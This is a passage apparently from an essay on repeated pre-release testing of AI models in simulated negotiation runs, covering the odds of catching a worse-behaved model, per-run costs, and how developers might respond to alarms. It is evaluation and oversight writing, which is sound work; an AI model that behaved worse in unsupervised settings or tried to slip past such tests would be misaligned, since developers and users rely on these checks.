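and the chance of catching the worse model is $0.896 \times 0.946 \approx 85\%$. This is about as accurate as twelve runs with a threshold of eight, but a normal model needs only 7.5 runs on average. Andon did something similar with Fable 5 when it followed five Arena runs with 24 more, though it had announced no threshold.

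Money is not the main obstacle to repeating runs. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so twelve runs of Opus 5.5 on its own would cost about $5,700. Games between several models cost more, but still very little compared with developing a model.

It is harder to get the developer to commit to acting on an alarm, because acting could delay or restrict a new model just when it is ready to sell. The developer would agree more readily if the response matched the strength of the evidence. An alarm from the first five runs might require only the second stage. A confirmed alarm might require the developer to postpone the release for two weeks while it investigates, or to keep the model out of unsupervised negotiations until a corrected version passes. The tester should also have the right to publish every result, including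 the clean ones, because readers cannot tell how often the test raises alarms if only the alarms are published.
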